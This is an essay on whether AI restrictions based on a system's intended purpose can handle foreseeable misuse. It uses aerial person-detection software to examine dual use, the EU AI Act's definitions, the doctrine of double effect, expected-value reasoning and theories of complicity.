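# Can AI use restrictions based on intended purpose survive foreseeable misuse?

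## What purpose-based rules say, and the objection to them

Many rules on artificial intelligence restrict a system because of what it is for. The best-known example is Google's former ban, from 2018, on technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. Such rules are easy to apply to a system with one evident use and much harder to apply to a system with several. For example, rescue crews, police forces and militaries all have reasons to want more or less the same software for finding and following people in aerial video.

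In June 2026, after police asked for help, firefighters in Australia used such software to find two hikers lost in the Snowy Mountains. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) reported that the drone's software identified the pair in the bush before a thermal camera zoomed in to confirm the find. The software gives each object in the camera feed a probability of being a person, and a pilot flies over to check the candidates. An inspector told the Canberra outlet Region Media about the example of an item with "a 35 per cent chance of being human", as relayed by the trade site DroneXL (2026). The threshold for alerting the pilot is deliberately low because someone the software misses could die, while a false alarm only leads to a detour.

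*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers from the past decade on detecting people in aerial images, identifying them, and recognising the same person again in later footage. It presents this work as a help to public safety, law enforcement and city management. One of the milestones it cites as motivation is Gorgon Stare, a 2011 Pentagon project that put up to 368 cameras on a drone over Iraq and Afghanistan and could watch a whole city continuously. Yet most of the public datasets it found that label only people are for search and rescue. Anyone looking for people from the air, whether for surveillance or rescue, faces the same technical obstacles (tiny figures, steep viewing angles, a moving camera).

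### Purpose and capability

A purpose-based restriction forbids making, supplying or using a system because of what it is for, while a capability-based restriction applies because of what a system can do, whatever its purpose. For example, "Do not supply aerial person detection for attacks on people" is purpose-based. A capability-based rule might be "Do not supply software that can detect a person from 100 metres up", which would apply to both the fire service and the air force.

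One law can define some terms by purpose and others by capability. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. It also defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can be applied without knowing what a model is for.

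Many people in the industry seem to draw their own line based on purpose. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on interviews with commercial AI firms about working for the US Department of Defense. No interviewee called the military use of AI an absolute deal breaker, but they distinguished dual-use technology from technology meant specifically for combat. One said the firm would probably draw the line at building things of "a uniquely military capability". That phrase describes capability, though the worry behind it is surely about purpose. Treating the two as the same is understandable when a technology has only one use, because its capability reveals its purpose, but that inference becomes unreliable when it has many uses.

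### Four senses of "purpose"

People use the word "purpose" for at least four things, which usually coincide for a toaster and often don't for software.

- The maker's aim is what the people who built the system wanted to achieve with it.
- The built-in function is what the design does when it runs. An aerial detector marks the human figures in an image and attaches a score to each.
- The advertised use is what the manual, the website and the sales staff tell customers to do with it.
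- The actual use is what customers do.

The same built-in function can be advertised for different uses. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a prototype that links a commercial drone to a workstation running a ready-made detector, and presents it as a contribution to surveillance. A mountain rescue team could fly much the same equipment and call it a rescue system without changing its function. Design does sometimes favour one use. For example, a detection threshold low enough for finding hikers would be reckless in a weapon sight. But it favours that use only slightly, because an operator can usually change a threshold without retraining the model.

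The Australian rescue shows a different gap. The software's use on the mountain is a matter of public record, but neither the agency nor the press coverage named its vendor, as DroneXL complained. Outsiders therefore don't know what its maker intended or advertised.

The clearest example involves the drones that the software runs on. The Chinese manufacturer DJI (2025) says it has never marketed drones for combat, and its policies prohibit military use, but armed forces use them anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cited evidence that militaries, including those of Russia and Ukraine, had modified DJI drones to carry small explosives. The case concerned the Pentagon's decision to list DJI as a "Chinese military company", which depended in part on whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The judge held that DJI's ban on military use was "irrelevant"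 because it did not change what the drones could do or what soldiers were doing with them.

An appeals court reversed this part of the ruling in August 2026 on procedural grounds. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, explained that the Pentagon had blacked out its own reasons for the finding and that the district judge could not supply others. The appeals court sent the question back without deciding whether the reasoning about dual use was sound. The district court's opinion therefore settles nothing in law, but DJI's stated aim still differs from how its drones are actually used.

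A system's purpose can also change without anyone breaking a policy or altering the software. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance. A category that rescuers devised to find people in need may likewise become an indicator of a security threat.

### The European definitions

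A law that depends on purpose has to choose among these senses, or at least specify what counts as evidence. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its specific context and conditions. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The evidence for the intention is what the provider writes or says in the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation.

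The definition is based on the provider's aim, as shown by the advertised use. This lets a regulator rely on documents instead of having to establish what the provider was thinking. The weakness is that the provider writes those documents.

Article 3(13) covers part of what the documents leave out. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The test is what a provider could reasonably predict, so a provider can't avoid it by choosing not to consider misuse. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change either definition. It is harder to say how well they fit a general-purpose system, which has no single built-in use.

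"Misuse" in this sense means any use that departs from the intended purpose, whether or not it is wrong. If a company sold an aerial detector for counting visitors at festivals and a fire crew used it to look for a lost child, the crew would be misusing it. If a police force tracked demonstrators with a detector that the seller advertised for that purpose, there would be no misuse, though other rules might forbid the tracking.

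Actual use also matters elsewhere in the Act. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* from the consolidated text of July 2026, exempts AI systems insofar as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same detector can therefore be exempt when an army uses it but covered when a fire service does.

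### Dual use

The property that causes this trouble is usually called dual use. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control law still uses it in roughly that way, for goods with both civil and military uses. That sense is too narrow for the aerial detector, because a stalker or a secret police force can do harm with it without being a military. In the broad sense, a technology is dual use if it can serve both acceptable and harmful ends.

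Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, sets out three views of what makes something dual use. Determinists look to the thing itself, intentionalists to what a user means to do with it, and contextualists to the social setting. Hähnel prefers the contextualist view with elements of the other two, and gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could select military targets or, after adaptation, identify cancer cells. The intentionalist view alone is not much help to a rule-maker, because almost anything can do harm in the hands of someone who wants it to, so almost everything would be dual use. DJI made a similar complaint in court, calling the Pentagon's test "limitless", and the district judge responded by requiring a *substantial* military application, not just a possible one.

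Some definitions of dual use depend on the maker's intent. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of research on language software, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that researchers developed without harmful intent. It excludes work whose main use is harmful, such as predicting which offenders will reoffend. This definition suits a checklist for well-meaning researchers, but it is less useful for judging purpose-based rules, because the dispute is about whether the maker's innocence should matter.

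### The objection

The objection to purpose-based rules can now be put as an argument.

1. A purpose-based restriction condemns a system only if its purpose is harmful.
2. A general capability, such as finding people in aerial video, has no harmful purpose.
3. Its supplier can foresee all the same that some people will use it to do harm.
4. Harm that a supplier foresees matters as much as harm that a supplier intends.
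5. So the restriction draws its line in the wrong place.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second depends on what the rule means by "purpose". If it means actual use, the premise is false as soon as someone uses the detector to help attack people. If it means advertised use, any supplier can make the premise true by changing how it describes the product. The premise is hardest to dispute for systems with very many uses. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), a draft written before the Act took its final form, argued that developers were producing more and more systems with no intended purpose at all, such as the language model GPT-3. Having no purpose is different from having an innocent one, but a rule that restricts only systems with a harmful purpose will cover neither kind.

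The third premise is usually true in a weak form. The supplier of a popular detector can be nearly certain that somebody will do harm with it, but far fewer suppliers know that a particular customer will do so next month. DJI acknowledged in court that combatants use its drones. Researchers foresee misuse too, at least in general terms. Of the 48 people who completed the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, yet the most common answer to a question about preventing misuse was that they took no steps (31.8%). The sample is small and mostly academic, so the survey is evidence that people can foresee misuse and do nothing about it, but weak evidence of how common that is.

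Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Many people who build AI would probably find that premise plausible. *Thorny Roses* cites a 2022 survey in which 59% of language-technology professionals agreed that it is unethical to build easily misusable systems. But one can think that foreseen harm matters a good deal without thinking that it matters as much as intended harm. According to the principle of double effect, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as an end or a means would not be. In addition, the customer usually does the harm, not the supplier of the detector, so the supplier's guilt, if any, is a matter of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong.

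Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the foreseen harm is comparable in size and likelihood to the harm the rule already forbids. A supplier who expects one customer in a million to stalk someone is not in the same position as a supplier who builds a targeting system to order. The second is that a rule should closely follow moral seriousness, but rules also have other functions.

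The objection can be split into three questions: whether the rule draws a usable line, whether that line matches a moral difference, and whether the rule prevents harm. A line is usable if the people who apply the rule can tell, from evidence they can get, which side a system falls on. Suppose a rule forbids supplying aerial detectors intended for attacks on people. If officials go by the sales material, the line is usable. Whether it matches a moral difference depends on the fourth premise. Whether the rule prevents harm depends on how easily an attacker can buy the rescue version instead. That seems quite easy, given ready-made detectors and a drone that Nguyen and colleagues price at about $3,000. The rule might still prevent some harm even if its line doesn't match a moral difference, for instance by keeping large companies from building finished weapons.

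### Why not restrict the capability instead?

A capability-based rule would avoid the objection, since applying it wouldn't require judging anyone's intentions, but it would also forbid good uses. A ban on detecting people from the air would have prohibited the software that found the two hikers, and would stop work on spotting swimmers in trouble at sea. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and treats it as one that every intervention faces.

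A narrower ban, on identifying people from the air but not on detecting them, would prevent only some misuse. Rescuers could still do their work, because they need to know that someone is there and can ask for a name later. The ban would also hinder a government that wanted a list of who attended a protest. But an attacker may need only a person's location, which detection provides.

Capability restrictions remain an option. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* argues that they will be increasingly warranted as the potential harm grows, as misuse becomes harder to stop by other means, and as new techniques make it possible to restrict harmful uses more precisely. Aerial person detection is hard to restrict precisely because the network that finds a hiker has no separate, removable part for finding a target.

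## Double effect: does it matter that the harm was foreseen but not intended?

The principle of double effect is the best-known reason for denying that foreseen harm matters as much as intended harm. If the principle is right, the fourth premise of the objection to purpose-based rules is false. That would not show that the rules are justified, because the principle has several conditions and only some of them concern purpose.

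### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Philosophers usually credit the principle to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was explaining why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had held that private people may not do this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, here saving your own life and killing the attacker, and that the act can be lawful if you intend only to save yourself. He added that using more violence than the defence requires makes the act wrong.

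Scholars disagree about how much of the modern principle is already in that passage. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, a paper from 1949, discusses a rival reading on which Aquinas forbade killing the attacker for its own sake but allowed it as a means of survival. Mangan thinks it more reasonable to read Aquinas as forbidding both. In its modern form the principle certainly rules out both, and Mangan gives it four conditions, all of which have to hold:

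1. The action in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both kill the same number of people, most who discuss the example think that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. If all the civilians had left town the night before, the tactical bomber's plan would still have worked, while the terror bomber's would have failed. Kamm, however, criticises the ban on intending harm in *Failures of Just War Theory* and considers cases in which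 terror bombing would be permissible.

### Why lack of intent is never enough

Careful defenders of double effect all agree that an act can be wrong even if its harm is unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor foresees the death and intends only to relieve the pain, but the act is plainly wrong because the benefit is far too small to justify the death.

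Proportion isn't enough either. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even if that means accepting more risk or giving up some of the benefit. The law of war similarly requires armies to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, warn them of attacks where circumstances permit, and move them away from military targets where feasible. A tactical bomber who could easily have warned the town and didn't bother has acted wrongly, though his intention is the same as before. *The Principle of Double Effect* (Stuchlik 2021), a recent defence, also adds a principle of due care to the principle of proportionality.

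So a supplier that says it never intended its product to hurt anyone has answered only part of the question. On this view, DJI's statement that it has never marketed drones for combat is relevant but would be far from a full defence.

### The four conditions applied to a vision model

Suppose a company sells a model that detects people in aerial video. It built the model for rescue services but expects, with good reason, that a few buyers will be armed groups who use it to find villagers to attack.

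Double effect requires the act itself to be good or neutral. Selling software seems to meet this condition, but the answer depends on how we describe the act. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, points out that any act is neutral if we describe it in little enough detail, for example as a doctor moving a hand or a company uploading a file. He therefore reads the condition as applying to the act as the person intends it. "Selling a detector to rescue services" then passes and "arming a militia" doesn't, but the condition now depends on intention too.

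In her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Suzanne Uniacke suggests testing for intention by asking whether the person's intention would still be fulfilled if the expected harm never happened. If no armed group ever used the detector, the company would still be helping rescue services, so it passes the test. A company that relied on armed groups for its revenue would intend the sales, but it could truthfully say that it gets paid whether or not anyone shoots. That sounds like an evasion, but the test doesn't show what is wrong with it.

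**Means.** The bad effect must not produce the good one, and here it doesn't, because rescuers will find hikers whether or not armed groups find villagers. The company would fail this condition if it advertised the detector with footage of successful attacks, because the attacks would then help sell the product. Roughley thinks the condition is redundant if it concerns the person's plan, and absurd if it concerns actual causes. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms depot, children nearby die, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths, which the pilot never wanted. If the condition concerns actual causes, the raid would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing, but was impermissible because the deaths led to the surrender.

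**Proportion.** Most of the work happens here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports five considerations from the Catholic tradition, and for the detector they point in different directions:

- The harm is very bad, since people die.
- It may depend only slightly on the sale, because the armed group could probably download a similar detector elsewhere.
- It is remote from the sale, because someone else has to decide to attack.
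- Some misuse is nearly certain, though not by any particular buyer.
- The company may have a strong duty to prevent it, given that it supplied the tool.

There is no formula for combining these. Mangan warns that the principle is a guide to judgement, and admits that moralists often reach opposite conclusions when they apply it to the same case. The duty to minimise harm is a little more definite. If the company could check its buyers at modest cost and turn away those with a record of attacks on civilians, it would have to do so before claiming that the remaining harm was an acceptable side effect.

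The company therefore meets the conditions about its aims fairly easily, but it could still be wrong to sell the model. A rule based only on purpose would allow the sale without requiring anyone to consider how many people were likely to die.

### The same model with a different aim

Suppose that two labs publish identical detectors on the same terms. Both expect that rescue teams will use the detector to save lives and that a militia will use it to hunt villagers. One lab publishes it for the rescue teams, while the other publishes it because it supports the militia and regards the rescues as good publicity.

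Under double effect, the rescue lab's release may be permissible, depending on whether the expected good is proportionate to the harm and what precautions the lab takes, while the militia lab's release is not. The model, its users and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, so only the labs' aims can explain the difference.

Two labs could upload the same detector, one to help a militia and the other to help rescuers. Double effect is a principle about acts, so it can treat these as different acts even though the file is the same. The case is a problem for a rule about artefacts, such as a ban on "technologies whose purpose is to injure people", which treats purpose as a property of the technology. An inspector holding a copy of the detector couldn't tell which lab it came from, and it would be strange to forbid one copy and allow the other when a villager would have the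 same reason to fear both.

A rule-maker could respond by regulating suppliers' conduct instead of the model, and by looking for evidence of their aims outside the file, where there would usually be some. The militia lab would probably answer the militia's support requests, tune the detector on footage of villages and neglect to check buyers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar reading of Aquinas, in which someone whose goal is to kill will tend to act more viciously than self-defence requires. So aims often matter partly because they affect what people do, and two labs with opposite aims would rarely behave identically for long.

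This evidence is weaker for general-purpose systems, where the same improvements help every kind of user. A large company's aim is also hard to identify. The engineers may be thinking about hikers while the sales staff are thinking about an army contract, and double effect includes no method for combining their intentions into one.

### When someone else does the harm

The tactical bomber kills the civilians directly, whereas a detector harms people only if a customer chooses to use it harmfully. Most dual-use cases differ from the bomber's in this way. Uniacke argues that they are not typical cases of double effect, although several writers had assumed that they were simply cases of it. In a typical case, the person causes the harm directly, is certain or nearly certain that it will follow, and usually can't avoid it. Someone facing a dual-use dilemma often can't estimate how likely misuse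 is, partly because it depends on what another person chooses to do.

She sees no reason in principle, though, why double effect couldn't apply to harm that another person does, and tries it on three examples:

- A driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid some children, and hits a pedestrian whom someone else has jostled into the car's path.
- The Gestapo threatens to torture or kill a hostage unless a person reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and the person refuses.
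- Someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that despite due care they will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill someone.

Uniacke thinks the bartender is probably closest to the dual-use case. Like the supplier of a detector, the bartender takes an active step, contributes to the harm only indirectly, and gives another person the means to do wrong. The person who refuses to answer the Gestapo is less similar because refusing doesn't give the torturers any means to do wrong.

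She concludes that you are responsible for what someone else does if you can reasonably foresee it and your action provides the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that you must take the harm into account beforehand and be able to justify yourself afterwards. How far you share the other person's guilt is a question about complicity. She adds that providing the means gives you a stronger duty to prevent the harm than people generally have. The company selling the detector should therefore work harder to stop its own customers attacking villages than to stop such attacks elsewhere.

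None of this depends much on intention. Uniacke herself asks whether we need double effect to see these points, and her scepticism seems to me hard to dismiss, since the points rest almost entirely on foresight and enabling. Hähnel replies that the similarities between dual use and double effect matter more than the differences, and that without attention to action and intention we lose sight of what the people with an interest in a technology are trying to achieve. That is a good reason to keep asking about aims, but it doesn't show that the four conditions can settle a dual-use case.

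Some history also supports Hähnel. Mangan's list of standard uses of the principle includes "material cooperation", which means contributing to another person's sin without sharing its aim. Theologians were therefore applying double effect to harm through other people's choices long before dual-use research became a concern.

### An expected-value alternative

In the same volume, Thomas Douglas examines an approach that begins with outcomes. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

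His example is a research project on whether a flu virus could be made to spread through the air between people. It has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. The expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, so the scientist shouldn't go ahead, and good intentions don't change that calculation.

Applied to the two labs, this approach can disagree with double effect. Suppose the detector has a 50% chance of saving 200 people and a 10% chance of helping the militia to kill 200. The expected value of publishing it, in lives, is

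0.5 × 200 − 0.1 × 200 = 100 − 20 = +80.

Not publishing has a value of zero. On these invented numbers, both labs should publish, including the militia lab, which wants the villagers dead. Under double effect, the militia lab is not permitted to publish, whatever the total is.

Douglas anticipates this sort of objection and suggests weighting outcomes by whether the person intends them as well as by their probability. People who use this method must at least state how much they think intentions matter. If an intended death counts *w* times as much as a foreseen one, the militia lab's total becomes 100 − 20*w*, which is negative when *w* is greater than 5. Someone who condemns the militia lab must then think either that intention makes a death more than five times as bad or, as absolutists about double effect would say, that the wrong of intending it can't be weighed this way at all.

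The two approaches can also disagree about the rescue lab. Suppose checking users before giving them access would reduce the expected number of people saved from 100 to 75, and the expected number killed from 20 to 2. The expected net number of lives saved would fall from 80 to 73, so expected value favours open release. Walzer's duty to minimise harm might favour the checks, but he was thinking of soldiers who accept risks themselves, whereas here most of the added risk would fall on lost hikers.

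Expected value is difficult to use because nobody knows these numbers. Douglas discusses this and other criticisms, including the lack of a common scale for different values, people's biases, and the time and expertise that the calculations need. He keeps expected value as a default standard for judging decisions but allows people to use simpler procedures to make them. For example, scientists might follow an easy rule while a regulator with more expertise does the calculations.

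A purpose test could be one of those easy rules. Products built to hurt people probably do more harm relative to their benefits than products built for rescue, and an employee can often recognise them without estimating any probabilities. Someone who thinks intentions don't matter in themselves could therefore still support a purpose test if it prevented enough harm and had few enough drawbacks.

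### Is recognising a target separable from striking it?

The company that depends on armed groups for revenue said it intended only the sale. Philosophers discuss this kind of defence as the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what a person does that it seems absurd to call them unintended. Roughley connects the problem with Pascal's complaint against the Jesuits that people could make almost anything permissible by redirecting their intentions. In the standard example, a doctor saves a mother by crushing the skull of a foetus trapped in the birth canal. The question is whether the doctor could claim to intend only the crushing and not the death.

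A supplier of targeting software could similarly claim that it intends the software to draw a box around a person, and that somebody else decides whether to fire. This is reasonable for a general detector, because most of the boxes it draws lead to no violence and it would still be useful if nobody ever fired. The claim is much less believable for a detector inside a munition that steers towards whatever is in the box, because the box's only use there is to guide the strike.

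Many systems fall between the two. Software that sorts drone footage for military analysts, as in Google's work on Project Maven for the Pentagon, may contribute to a strike only after several people have made decisions. A test for when a harm is close enough to count as intended would help, but Roughley explains why the obvious ones fail. If a causal connection were enough, a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb would intend the foetus's death, which defenders of double effect deny. If the harm had to follow by definition, even crushing someone's skull wouldn't count as intending to kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

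Warren Quinn proposed avoiding the problem by replacing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with one between direct and indirect agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harm is direct if it comes to people partly because an agent deliberately involves them in something in a way that serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm itself does not. It then no longer matters whether the maker of the guided munition "intends" people's deaths, because the maker plans for the software to track people, and the product works by tracking them. The seller of a rescue detector has no such plan for the villagers, so harm to them is indirect.

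Quinn's distinction also applies to surveillance. Someone who builds a system to identify demonstrators involves them deliberately, and if demonstrators are imprisoned because of it, the harm looks direct even if the builder regrets it. So a rule based on this distinction would cover more than a rule against systems intended to injure.

But direct harm isn't always wrong. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades harms himself directly, and most people admire him. Defenders of double effect usually explain why he may do this by saying that he merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm as a means of saving the others. It is then hard to maintain that the soldier who jumps merely foresees his death. Quinn claims only that direct harm needs more benefit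 to justify it than indirect harm does. Read this way, a harmful purpose is a reason for a supplier to meet a higher standard, but not always a reason for a ban.

### Do intentions settle what is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon raised the more basic objection that a person's intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory with a children's hospital nearby. It would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs, because he wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

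In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this line of criticism, Scanlon explains that intentions bear on how well someone deliberated. An intention to harm can show what is wrong with a person's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible. On this view, the militia lab reasons appallingly, but its release is permissible if the rescue lab's release is.

Roughley reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. He points out that "merely foreseeing" is a misleading description. Someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that a hangover may follow, accepts the hangover as well as predicting it. In the same way, a company that sells a detector despite expecting attacks has accepted them. Roughley argues that what seems right about double effect is better explained by how probable the person thought the harm was, together with a separate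 assessment of their attitudes.

Defenders can reply that there is a strict constraint against using people's deaths for one's own ends, and that no calculation about consequences explains it. I find that plausible for the terror bomber, but it is less clear what follows for a supplier, whose customers make the final choice. A regulator can consider aims without resolving this dispute. If the militia lab wants the villagers dead, it will probably help the militia again next year, and that prediction is useful even if Scanlon is right.

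### People may infer the purpose from the harm

All these arguments assume that we can establish what someone intended before judging what they did. An experiment in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) casts doubt on that. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to increase profits and says that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. The programme harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other.

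Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said he had not helped it intentionally. His stated attitude was the same in both stories. People also gave far more blame than praise. A second experiment, with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill, had a similar result. In that experiment, 77% called putting the soldiers in the line of fire intentional, while 70% said taking them out of it was not.

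The samples were small, but the finding has held up. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found a larger gap, in which 90.5% called the harm intentional but only 7.5% called the benefit intentional. The effect was stronger among people in managerial positions, which may be relevant to companies whose managers apply purpose tests.

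Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral, while others think people attribute further attitudes to the chairman. The percentages also can't be applied directly to AI, because Knobe asked whether someone acted intentionally, not what a product was for, and few suppliers say, as the chairman did, that they don't care about the harm. Still, the results suggest that reviewers who know a detector has helped to kill people may be quicker to conclude that killing was its purpose, while reviewers who know only about the rescues may conclude that it wasn't. A purpose test would then partly reflect a judgement about harm that the reviewers had already made. This is a reason to prefer definitions based on the provider's documents, like the EU AI Act's, despite their weakness.

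### How much of a purpose test double effect supports

Double effect doesn't support a general ban on weapons. In the passage that Mangan translates, Aquinas allows people with public authority to intend to kill for the common good, and gives the example of a soldier fighting the enemy. A company that refuses to build any weapon therefore needs another reason, such as doubts about how its customers will fight. Double effect rules out intending harm that it would be *wrong* to intend, like the massacre of the villagers.

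Within those limits, the principle of double effect gives a purpose test a partial role. A rule based on the whole principle would turn down the militia lab because of its aim. The rescue lab would need more than an innocent aim to be approved. It would also have to show that the lives it expected to save justified the deaths it expected, and that it had taken reasonable steps to limit those deaths, such as checking who was asking for the model.

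## Complicity: when does supplying a capability make the supplier a party to the wrong?

The doctrine of double effect doesn't settle when a company that sells an aerial detector shares the guilt of a customer who uses it to attack villagers. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong that someone else commits. People who rob a bank together are more than complicit, because each commits the robbery, and someone who forgives them years later isn't complicit, because forgiveness comes too late to contribute. Most suppliers of general software fall somewhere between these two cases.

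### Three accounts of complicity

Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* is about responsibility for what groups do, holds that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, whether or not their own part made a difference (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). This requires a participatory intention, his term for an individual's intention to do their part in something that several people do together, as when one person buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese. Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that this responsibility adds to the ordinary responsibility people have for what they cause.

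Kutz's account can cover people who don't share the aims of the organization they work for. He discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer may dislike the company's aims, but Kutz thinks that constantly working with it is enough for a participatory intention. He says much the same about Miriam, a pacifist whose university lab has Defense Department funding for a technology that will probably go into weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that we can't make sense of her work there without assuming that she is working towards the department's goal.

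Pauer-Studer objects that this is a claim about Miriam's psychology, and that some people deceive themselves well enough to feel no tension. She would ask instead whether Miriam can coherently describe her work as harmless, given her employer's rules and aims. That question seems more useful for employees of AI companies, because a contract or a product plan is easier to inspect than an engineer's state of mind.

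The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that people become complicit in a wrong only by causally contributing to it. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult 2024) describes Gardner's division of morality into two parts, one about people's own conduct and the other about their contributions to the conduct of others. If someone pays a hitman, only the hitman is the killer, but the client has to answer for causing the hitman to kill. On Gardner's account, an accomplice doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aim, but their help must actually contribute to the wrong. If an armed group downloaded a detector and never got it working, the supplier would not be complicit in the group's attacks.

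Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, rejects the requirement that an accomplice's help causally contribute to the wrong. It is often impossible to tell what aid or encouragement caused, so he thinks it is enough in a particular case that the help *could* have contributed. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the causal requirement because holding people to account for an event assumes that their actions and intentions help explain why it happened. Without that assumption, it is hard to see what blame would be for. For suppliers, the disagreement matters mainly when their help failed or was redundant.

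Lepora and Goodin also require a contribution, actual or potential, and add conditions about knowledge. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, list their minimum conditions:

- The contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The contributor knows that they are contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
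- The contributor knows that what they are contributing to is wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

A supplier can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes the complicity worse. Someone who meets the conditions for complicity has "a case to answer", and may have a good answer. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) discuss the aid agencies that fed and treated Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, knowing that the forces responsible for it controlled the camps and diverted aid. They consider the agencies complicit in those forces' use of refugees as human shields, but still think medical help was justified at the height of a cholera epidemic. A company that sells rescue software, knowing that a few of its buyers are armed groups, is in a loosely similar position, though its product is rarely needed as urgently as cholera treatment.

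### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theology has long distinguished formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, is always wrong. Material cooperation lacks that shared aim and can be permissible under much the same conditions that double effect sets for other harms, including a proportionate reason.

Theologians also distinguish immediate material cooperation, in which the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, from mediate cooperation, in which the helper supplies something that the wrongdoer uses. A technician who operates the detector during a massacre cooperates immediately, and theologians generally don't excuse this when the wrong is grave, even if the technician privately hopes that the detector fails. A company that sold the detector months earlier cooperates mediately, so its reasons for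 selling count.

### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin turn considerations like these into a formula, which Joseph Reagle sets out in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is complicit blameworthiness, the blame someone bears for their contribution before we consider whether it was justified overall. The other letters stand for four factors.

- **Badness (BF)** is how bad the main wrong is.
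- **Responsibility (RF)** depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing, and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame.
- **Contribution (CF)** covers how central the help was, how close it was to the harm, whether the contributor could reverse it, when it came, what part the contributor had in the planning, and how far they adapted to the wrongdoer's plan.
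- **Shared purpose (SP)** is how far the contributor's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly they hold those aims, and how much the aims guide what they do.

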